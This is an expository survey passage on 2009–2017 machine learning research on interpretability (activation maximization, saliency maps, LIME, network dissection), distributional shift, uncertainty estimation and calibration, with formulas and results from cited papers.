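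"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al., 2017) gives two reasons for studying robustness, one from security and one from the study of what networks learn. Classifiers were moving into security-critical systems such as self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, so resistance to deliberate attack was becoming a design goal. The paper also treats adversarial examples as a sign that networks were not learning the underlying concepts robustly, which is close to what Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded in 2014. It does not give catastrophe from advanced AI as a reason.

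## Seeing what a neural network has learned, 2009 to 2017

The gradient that an attacker uses to fool a network can also help a researcher find out what the network has learned. The attacker stays close to a real photograph, while the researcher usually starts from a blank or random image and changes it as much as needed to activate a chosen part of the network. This method predates the 2012 ImageNet result and was one of the first in interpretability, which is research on what a trained model has learned and why it gives the outputs it does.

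### Activation maximization

In the first layer of an image network, every weight belongs to a pixel, so a researcher can print a unit's weights as a small picture and see, for instance, an edge or a pen stroke. Units in higher layers have weights on other units, which leaves nothing to print. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed searching for the input that makes such a unit respond most strongly:

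$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho}\; h_{ij}(\theta, x).$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, which no longer change. The condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the overall magnitude of the pixel values, because otherwise scaling up the whole image would often be enough to raise the activation.

To solve this, Erhan and colleagues filled an image with random pixel values and used backpropagation to find how the activation changed with each pixel. They adjusted all the pixels slightly in the direction that raised the activation, rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the training images, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising. They called the technique activation maximization.

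Erhan and colleagues adjusted random images to strongly activate individual units in networks with three hidden layers, some trained on handwritten digits and some on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. In the digit networks, the images for some third-layer units resembled digits. In the photograph networks, the images for some higher-layer units showed corners. The activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the image and could easily have many separate peaks, but nine random starting images mostly led to the same picture. When the researchers showed each picture to the other units in the layer, it mostly activated the unit they had made it for.

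The method worked less well on larger images. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starting images no longer led to the same result. The photographs that AlexNet classified have more than a hundred times as many pixels. Erhan and colleagues suspected that expecting a simple picture of a high-level unit was unrealistic as images grew, but they hoped that convolutional networks would make it easier. They wanted to understand how and why deep networks work, and they compared their approach to how neuroscientists study single neurons.

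Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, tried the method on a network trained on ImageNet. The three Oxford researchers maximised the score of a whole category $c$ instead of the activation of a hidden unit:

$$\arg\max_I\; S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2 .$$

The second term penalises extreme pixel values. The method used the score before softmax because a category's softmax probability can also rise when the scores of all other categories fall, and an image that lowers every score except the one for dogs need not look like a dog. The resulting pictures were recognisable, though each mixed several aspects of the object's appearance.

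"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" came out in the same month as the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks, and the calculations are nearly the same. Both papers altered an image to raise the network's score for a chosen category. Szegedy and colleagues did this to existing images, choosing a wrong category, and the changes were too small to see. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and got something like a picture of the category. It is a bit surprising that starting from a blank image worked as well as it did.

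### Noise and regularization

Using gradient ascent to generate an image that shows what a network has learned often doesn't work. Without further constraints, the image fills with fine, meaningless texture to which the network responds strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) connects this to adversarial examples. Training shapes a network's behaviour on photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and gradient ascent can produce images outside that fraction. The network's design also contributes, because some layers skip positions in the image and pooling layers keep only one value from each small neighbourhood, usually the largest. Backpropagation through such layers gives some pixels systematically larger gradients than others, in a checkerboard pattern. Olah and his co-authors did not think this was the full explanation.

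The usual remedy is regularization, which here means building in a preference for images that resemble natural ones. In its simplest form one maximises

$$a(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $a$ is the activation and $R$ is a penalty that is large for unnatural images. A researcher can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image slightly at every step, which suppresses the noise but also real edges. Another option is to shift, rotate or rescale the image a little at random before each step. A fine texture that only works in one exact position then gains very little. The most lifelike pictures come from training another model to generate realistic images and searching only among its outputs. However, it is then hard to know whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the image generator.

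Much of the progress between 2013 and 2017 was in regularization. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several simple kinds of regularization and was released with free software that also displayed a network's activations live as the user moved in front of a webcam.

The best-known pictures came from Google the same month. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the network's score for a category such as "banana", while requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in photographs. Every picture they made for "dumbbell" included part of a muscular arm, and they suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. This flaw could easily have no effect on the network's accuracy score, since test photographs of dumbbells probably contain arms too.

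The same blog post introduced the technique later known as DeepDream. Instead of a category, the user chooses a layer and a photograph, and the program amplifies whatever that layer already detects in the photograph. *Feature Visualization* gives the objective as the sum of the squared activations, $\sum_k a_k^2$. Its slope with respect to $a_k$ is $2a_k$, so the program favors increasing the activations that are already strongest. A cloud that slightly resembles a bird becomes more birdlike, which activates the bird-related units more, and after many rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky. Mordvintsev and colleagues thought the method could help check what a network had learned and improve its design, and they wondered whether artists might use it.

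By 2017 the pictures were much clearer, but a single picture could still mislead. For one unit in GoogLeNet, ordinary optimisation produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several pictures at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. The new pictures shared a fur texture, but some had no eyes. The unit also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggested to the researchers that single units may not be the right parts to study.

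*Feature Visualization* is a borderline case of outside work, but leaving it out changes little because the main method was in place by 2015. Olah and his co-authors expected that the technique would never be enough by itself. In the March 2018 sequel, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the team acknowledged that its pictures of units had not shown how those units affect what the network does.

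### Projections, occlusion and the faults in AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus worked from real photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which appeared in November 2013, thirteen months after the ImageNet result and a month before the paper on adversarial examples. If interpretability counts as safety-relevant, the first safety-relevant research came at most thirteen months after the ImageNet result.

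Zeiler and Fergus, at New York University, ran a photograph through the network, picked one activation in some layer and set all the others in that layer to zero. They then worked backwards to the pixels, roughly undoing each operation. Pooling is hard to undo because it discards the position of the value it keeps, so they recorded these positions during the forward pass and used them to put the values back. The result looks like a piece of the original photograph in which the parts that caused the activation stand out.

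They did this for each feature, using the nine photographs that activated it most. In one case the nine photographs seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed that the feature responded to grass in the background. Features in the second layer responded to corners and edges, and those in the third to textures such as mesh. Features in the fourth layer responded to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and some in the fifth responded to whole objects such as keyboards.

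Zeiler and Fergus used the method to find two faults in AlexNet. Many first-layer features picked up either very fine or very coarse detail, with little in between. The second layer contained aliasing artefacts, which are false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely. AlexNet's first layer processed patches of 11 by 11 pixels, spaced four pixels apart. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the patches to 7 by 7 pixels and the spacing to two. This lowered the top-5 error of a single network from 18.1% in their own copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. They then combined six networks, some of which also had wider layers, and reached 14.8%, compared with AlexNet's 15.3%.

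This is good evidence that looking inside a network can be useful, but it is one case, and ordinary trial and error might have led to the same change. Researchers could also have seen the fault in the first layer without the new method, by viewing that layer's weights directly. Zeiler and Fergus had practical and scientific motives. They found it "deeply unsatisfactory" that nobody knew why these networks worked, and argued that without this knowledge, people could develop better ones only by trial and error.

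"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also tested whether the network recognised objects or guessed from their surroundings. The researchers slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct category at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to the lettering, but covering a wheel reduced the probability of the correct category more. An accurate picture of the strongest feature can therefore fail to show what the answer depends on. The occlusion test measures that dependence more directly, although the training images rarely contained anything like a grey square.

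### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues had a quicker way to find the important pixels. In a plain weighted sum, they reasoned, the size of each weight tells how much its pixel matters. Very close to a particular image $I_0$, one can treat a deep network as a weighted sum too:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

A single backward pass gives all of $w$. Each pixel has three colour values and so three slopes, and the researchers kept the one with the largest absolute value:

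$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}| .$$

Displayed as brightness, $M$ is a saliency map. The bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

They tested the maps by using them to locate objects in ImageNet's 2013 localisation contest, with a standard program to extend the bright areas to the whole object. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Unlike the winning entry, their network had been trained only on category labels, not object locations, so the result shows that the maps contain some information about location.

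Saliency maps may not explain why a network classified an image as it did. They show the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, which describes the effect of a tiny change in that pixel. This can differ from what the pixel contributes to the score. In a weighted sum, for example, a pixel with the value zero contributes nothing, however large its weight. The fast gradient sign method uses very similar slopes to fool networks, so a bright area may show where the network is easy to disturb rather than what it relied on. Researchers tested these maps more rigorously after 2017.

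Simonyan and colleagues also showed that Zeiler and Fergus's projections are almost the same as gradients. They differ only where the network replaces negative numbers with zero. There, backpropagation blocks the signal if the number on the way up was negative, while Zeiler and Fergus's method blocks it if the signal on the way down is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that Zeiler and Fergus's method did not produce sharp, recognisable pictures for the higher layers of a network built without pooling. Such a network has no recorded positions to put values back into. Some of the sharpness of the original pictures may therefore have come from the photograph, through the positions recorded during pooling, rather than from the feature under study.

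### Single units in networks that read text

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), by Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei at Stanford, was the first careful look inside networks trained on real text. The researchers trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system. A recurrent network reads one character at a time and carries numbers forward from step to step. The LSTM, the type they examined most closely, stores these numbers in memory cells and learns when to keep, change or erase them. To see what a cell did, the researchers coloured each character of a text according to the cell's value at that point.

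Karpathy and colleagues found one cell that started each line at a high value and declined with every character until the line ended, so it tracked the line's length. Another switched on inside quotation marks. In the Linux code, other cells responded to the condition of an "if" statement, to comments, and to the depth of indentation. Training passed the gradient back through only 100 characters, yet the quotation cell kept track of a quotation for about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the cell had developed on shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones. Their examples show that such cells exist but give little indication of how common they are. The researchers worried that poor understanding of these networks made it harder to design better ones.

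Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found that a single unit in their network tracked whether a review was favourable. They trained the network for a month to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which were favourable. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise favourable reviews from the network's 4,096 units, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. That unit alone classified 92.30% of a standard set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

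They then held the unit at a fixed value while the network wrote new text. At 1 it produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it produced mostly complaints, though some of these contained favourable sentences too. Changing the unit therefore changed what the network wrote, which is stronger evidence than Karpathy and colleagues had for their cells. A cell that is active inside quotation marks might play no part in the network's predictions.

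The three researchers worked at OpenAI, so their work does not count as outside work under the strict funder test. But they said they aimed to learn useful representations from unlabelled text, and their argument does not depend on advanced AI being dangerous.

### LIME and the husky experiment

Apart from the occlusion test, all of these methods require access to a network's insides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method that would explain single predictions of any classifier, neural network or not. The three University of Washington researchers called it LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For a photograph it goes like this:

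1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run every copy through the classifier and record the probability of the category in question.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts those probabilities from which patches are present, giving more importance to copies that are close to the original.
5. Show the user the few patches with the largest weights.

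For a text, LIME removes words instead of patches. Written out, the fourth step minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ the list of patches that remain in it, $g$ the weighted sum, and $\pi_x(z)$ a number that shrinks as $z$ gets further from the original $x$. A limit on the number of patches in $g$, ten in one of their examples, keeps the explanation short enough to read.

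The explanation holds only near the chosen input and can consist only of patches or words. Ribeiro and colleagues point out, for example, that no selection of patches could explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

One test of LIME used a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in an old collection of internet posts. It got 94% right on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored 88.6% on the held-out messages and 69.0% on the web pages. Someone choosing by accuracy on the messages would have picked the first classifier, which was worse for practical use. People without expertise in machine learning usually picked the second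 after seeing explanations.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

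The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the students the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and asked again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
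| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the explanations seem to be the only likely cause. The drop in trust is harder to interpret. No comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, and being asked the same question again may have made some students more suspicious. A useful explanation should also maintain trust in a good model while lowering it in a bad one, but the experiment included only a bad classifier, so it could not test whether trust in a good one would hold. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sample was small.

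"Why Should I Trust You?" (2016) addresses the concern that people will not use models they do not trust, or will act on wrong predictions. It warns that the consequences of blind faith in predictions used for medical diagnosis or terrorism detection "may be catastrophic", wording that would produce a false match in a search of old papers for the vocabulary of AI risk.

### Units or directions

Much of this work assumes that it makes sense to interpret single units. Szegedy and colleagues challenged this in the first half of the paper that introduced adversarial examples. Two of the co-authors, Dumitru Erhan and Rob Fergus, had helped develop the visualization methods that depended on that assumption.

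Suppose a layer has $n$ units, and let $\phi(x)$ be the list of their activations for an image $x$. Choosing unit $i$ amounts to choosing a direction $e_i$ in an $n$-dimensional space, and one can just as well choose a direction $v$ at random, which mixes all the units in arbitrary proportions. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the held-out images that maximise

$$\langle \phi(x), e_i\rangle \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \phi(x), v\rangle,$$

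and compared the two groups. For a single unit, the top images tended to share some property, such as a diagonal stroke in handwritten digits. But the same was true of random directions, both for digits and for AlexNet's photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in its separate units.

The comparison tested whether a person would see the top few images for a direction as related. This test is easy to pass, because images with high values in the same direction may well be similar in other ways, and people are good at finding something that ten pictures have in common. Szegedy and colleagues judged their examples by eye and did not score them or count how many directions failed.

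Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human eye with a score. The MIT group assembled a large set of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For every unit $k$ they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the regions $M_k$ above it. They then compared these regions with the regions $L_c$ that people had labelled with concept $c$:

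$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

"Network Dissection" (2017) scored each unit in a vision network against a set of human-labelled concepts. For each concept, it compared the image regions where the unit was most active with the regions labelled as that concept. The score was the total area where the two overlapped, across all images, divided by the total area they covered together. If a unit's best score was above 0.04, the paper counted the unit as a detector of that concept. It then counted how many different concepts had a detector in each layer.

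To test the claim about random directions, they took a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places and randomly rotated the space of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all 256 old ones. This changed the activations from $f(x)$ to $r = Qf(x)$. If the rest of the network is $g$, replacing $g(r)$ with $g(Q^\top r)$ undoes the rotation, so the network as a whole gives exactly the same answers as before. The rotation reduced the number of different concepts by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If concepts were equally common in every direction, the rotation would have changed which ones appeared but not how many. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, reports that a full rotation also caused large losses in two other versions of AlexNet, one of them trained on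 ImageNet.

The result depends on the list of concepts, because a unit that responds to something recognisable but missing from the list isn't counted. An overlap of 0.04 is also a low threshold. Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement, considering only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. But these weaknesses affect original and rotated units alike, so they probably don't explain the 80% difference between them.

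The two findings are compatible. Szegedy and colleagues showed that random directions can look meaningful. Bau and colleagues showed that directions matching a known concept are much more common among the units, though a fifth of the concepts remained after the rotation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried both and found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units. Neither result shows that units are the best directions, and the unit for cats, foxes and cars suggests that some are poor ones. Sutskever, who also co-wrote the 2013 paper, helped to find the sentiment unit four years later, a very clear example of a single meaningful unit.

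Bau and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, slightly improved accuracy but greatly reduced the number of concept detectors. An engineer who chose between networks by accuracy alone could unknowingly pick one that was harder to understand.

### The charge that interpretability had no definition

By 2016 researchers were calling many different things interpretable, but few explained what they meant. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reviewed the literature and concluded that the term was ill-defined, with no unwritten definition that everyone shared, and that claims about interpretability had a "quasi-scientific character".

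Lipton found that people wanted interpretability for several reasons, including trust, discovering causes, coping with new conditions, and fairness. In each case, test scores did not measure something people cared about once a model was in use. He cited a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Test data from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem.

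Lipton also distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model's output without necessarily describing the mechanism. Transparency can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training method has known properties. LIME provides post-hoc explanations, while the dispute over units concerns transparency, specifically whether the parts of a network have meanings, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Lipton pointed out that people can also explain their decisions, although nobody can inspect the workings of their brains.

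Lipton disputed many researchers' assumption that simple models such as weighted sums are interpretable and deep networks are not. A weighted sum with thousands of inputs is too large for anyone to grasp, and its weights can change sign depending on which other inputs are included. For instance, vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes age and weak immunity. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) still begins its discussion of interpretability with Lipton's observation that the term covers more than one concept.

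In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and Been Kim of Google proposed ways to test claims about interpretability in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They described three kinds of test and wanted researchers to choose the one that fit their claim. In the most demanding, people use the explanations in their actual work, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding test gives ordinary people a simplified task. The least demanding involves no people and measures a formal property as a stand-in for interpretability, which makes sense only if earlier studies with people have shown that the property matters.

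Under this scheme, the husky experiment is a simplified task with human subjects, and the rotation test uses a formal stand-in that Bau and colleagues had partly checked against human judgement. Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of directions hardly fits, because the researchers were their own judges. Zeiler and Fergus's repair of AlexNet is probably the closest to a test in real work, because they used their pictures to do their own job and measured the improvement. However, no second team tried to improve the same network without the pictures.

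## Overconfidence, unfamiliar data and formal verification, 2009 to 2017

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a text classifier that did well on held-out messages but much worse on web pages about the same subjects. The drop was an effect of distributional shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Testing on held-out data rarely reveals this problem, because that data normally comes from the same collection as the training data. Before 2018, researchers tried to correct for the shift in advance, to detect when a network's answer was unreliable, and to prove how very small networks would behave on every input in a given range.

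### Reweighting the training data

Let $p_0(x)$ be how often an input $x$ occurs in training and $p^*(x)$ how often it occurs in use. Covariate shift is the case in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, so that $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$. One can then estimate a model's average loss in use from training examples alone, because

$$\sum_x p^*(x)\,L(x) \;=\; \sum_x p_0(x)\,\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,L(x).$$

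The right-hand side is an average over the training data, with each example weighted by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. Training on the weighted loss fits the model to the conditions of use. The idea comes from statistics. Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proves that with enough data this ratio is the best weight when the model is too simple to match the truth everywhere. One application is to sample surveys, which often reach some groups more than others.

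The correction works badly when the two distributions barely overlap. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training photographs show daytime scenes and ten show night scenes, but half the scenes in use are at night. Each day photograph gets a weight of about 0.5 and each night photograph a weight of 50. The ten night photographs carry half the total weight, and a wrong label on one of them does as much damage as wrong labels on 99 day photographs. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is about 40 here. The 1,000 photographs therefore provide roughly as much information as 40 from the right mixture. If there were no night photographs, the weight for night scenes would have a zero in its denominator and there would be nothing to reweight.

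Researchers also have to know the ratio, which for photographs means comparing probabilities over many thousands of pixel values. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* warns that estimating the two distributions separately and then dividing tends to work poorly. Better estimates of the ratio don't make up for the missing night photographs, and checking the assumption that the right answers stay the same requires labels from the new data.

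### Models that do worse on other datasets

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, measured the distributional shift between the standard photograph datasets in computer vision. Most of these came from the internet, and most of their makers had wanted a varied sample of the visual world. Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. With only cropped pictures of cars, from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The car pictures in Caltech-101 were mostly side views, for instance, and those in ImageNet included a lot of racing cars.

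They then trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on all six. They scored each test by average precision, which is high when a model ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them. The mean was 53.4% when training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they didn't. The drop varied widely between datasets. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9% on that dataset's test pictures and 26.7% on the others, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC, another standard collection, scored 35.2% and 32.6%.

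Some datasets are easier than others, so individual comparisons are hard to interpret. A person classifier trained on ImageNet did better on the other datasets than on ImageNet itself. But both overall means give each dataset equal weight as a test set, so differences in difficulty cancel out, and the fall from 53.4% to 27.5% is good evidence of a real problem.

Reweighting would have fixed only part of the problem. If a dataset's only cars are racing cars seen from behind, reweighting can't supply the missing examples of family cars seen from the side. Torralba and Efros also point out that people label the same thing differently, as "grass" or "lawn", which violates the assumption that the right answers stay the same. Adding data from other datasets had limited value. For detecting cars in PASCAL VOC, they estimated that one LabelMe example was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL example.

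Torralba and Efros wanted to know whether computer vision researchers were measuring the right thing, and the US Office of Naval Research helped pay for the research. Their classifiers were support vector machines working on hand-designed features, and their paper came out a year before AlexNet, so it does not shorten the production delay. But dataset bias outlasted these older methods, and *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) re-examined it for deep learning and still called it an open problem.

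### Dropout at test time

A model that does badly on unfamiliar data is less dangerous if its confidence also falls there, because a person can then handle the difficult cases. Softmax probabilities often stay high on such data, as the confident labels for unrecognisable images had shown. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) attribute this to using a single set of weights. Many sets of weights would fit the training data equally well but disagree about inputs far from it. An ordinary network uses only one of them, and softmax can turn its output into a probability close to 1.

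The Bayesian remedy is to average over all the plausible weights $\omega$, in proportion to how probable each set is given the training data $D$:

$$p(y\,|\,x, D) = \int p(y\,|\,x,\omega)\,p(\omega\,|\,D)\,d\omega .$$

Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network. Gal and Ghahramani, at the University of Cambridge, proposed a cheap approximation based on dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani left it on and ran the same input through the network $T$ times, with different units missing each time. The average of the outputs $\hat y_t$ is the prediction, and their spread indicates the uncertainty. For a single numerical output,

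$$\bar y = \frac1T\sum_t \hat y_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac1T\sum_t \hat y_t^{\,2} - \bar y^{\,2},$$

where $\tau^{-1}$ allows for noise in the data. They also proved that training with dropout is equivalent to fitting a particular approximation of the Bayesian average. The method needs no retraining if the network already used dropout.

In one test, networks trained on carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii had to predict values well beyond the last measurement. An ordinary network confidently predicted a value that made no sense. Leaving dropout on did not improve the prediction, but the spread of predictions grew. The spread kept increasing in networks with $\max(0, \cdot)$ units but levelled off in those with another common type of unit.

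They also rotated a handwritten 1 in steps to make twelve images. The network labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the images in the middle, the softmax output for the winning digit ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between runs, so a single run could have given a very confident 5. On each of ten small prediction problems, such as predicting house prices or the strength of concrete, the method gave the true values a higher probability than two specialised Bayesian methods did. However, those networks had only 50 to 100 units, about a ten-thousandth as many as AlexNet.

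### Ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubted the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. They argued that a sensible distribution over weights has to depend on the data, whereas engineers often choose the dropout rate in advance. They thought it more plausible that dropout works by averaging many overlapping networks, in which case one could average separate networks instead.

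Their method is to train about five networks on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and random order of examples, and to average their probabilities. If two networks each give 99% to the same category, the average is still 99%, but if they give it to different categories, each category averages about 50%. The networks tend to agree where the training data determines the answer and to disagree elsewhere. The three DeepMind researchers also recommended adversarial training as an optional extra, but its benefit shrank as they added networks.

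On ImageNet, the top guess was wrong for 22.2% of pictures with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The average loss also fell, from 0.96 with one network to 0.81 with five, so the predicted probabilities had improved too. The researchers also trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters to test their response to unfamiliar inputs. They measured uncertainty by the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when all categories are equally likely. The entropy for letters rose much faster with the number of networks than with the number of dropout runs, and dropout still gave some letters a confident label.

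An ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share. The members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. Goodfellow and colleagues had also found that averaging networks helped little against adversarial examples. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

### The highest softmax probability as a warning sign

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest softmax probability of a single ordinary network, $\max_k p_k$, to measure how familiar an input was. This probability was an unreliable measure of confidence on unfamiliar data. A digit classifier, for example, gave random noise an average of 91%. But it tended to give real digits a higher probability, and detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires that they score lower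 than familiar ones.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Average confidence on unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
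| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 92% | 85% |
| *Wall Street Journal* articles | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| *Wall Street Journal* articles | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The method was weakest on weblogs, which are closest in style to newspaper text. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a model is also more likely to be right about data that resembles its training data. The same score also detected ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a correctly classified picture scored higher than a misclassified one 93% of the time.

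Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the method as a baseline for others to beat. Eight months later, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported much better detection, also without retraining the network. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and still describes their baseline as a general-purpose method that is hard to beat.

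Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper is debatable as an example of outside work. They write that estimating when a model is in error is "of great concern to AI Safety", and cite *Concrete Problems*, which was then four months old. Their example is a medical system that fails to flag a doubtful diagnosis, and they don't mention catastrophe from advanced AI, so the paper counts as outside work on a literal reading of the purpose test. But the safety agenda was at least part of their reason for the work, so it is safer not to rest an argument on this paper. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' paper is easier to count as outside work, because it cites the same agenda only for the remark that confident errors can be harmful or offensive.

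### Calibration

Ranking inputs by confidence is enough to flag the worst ones. A doctor who has to weigh a model's 90% against other evidence needs the number itself to be right. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If $\hat Y$ is the predicted category and $\hat P$ the confidence, perfect calibration means that

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad\text{for every } p .$$

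The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. One sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| .$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points. Each group holds half the predictions, so the calibration error is $\tfrac12 \cdot 15 + \tfrac12 \cdot 5 = 10$ points.

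Researchers in 2005 had found neural networks to be well calibrated on simple two-way decisions. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) were surprised to find that newer networks were not well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network with a 1998 design had a calibration error of 4.85 points. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.53 points, mostly from overconfidence. Calibration errors of 4 to 10 points were typical across their tests.

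Guo and colleagues at Cornell University suspected that the loss function was partly responsible. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss $-\log p_y$ further only by becoming more confident, and a larger network can do this to a greater extent. In one training run, the loss on test data rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Calibration also got worse with greater depth and width, weaker penalties on large weights, and batch normalization. The group did not claim to have shown that any of these was the cause.

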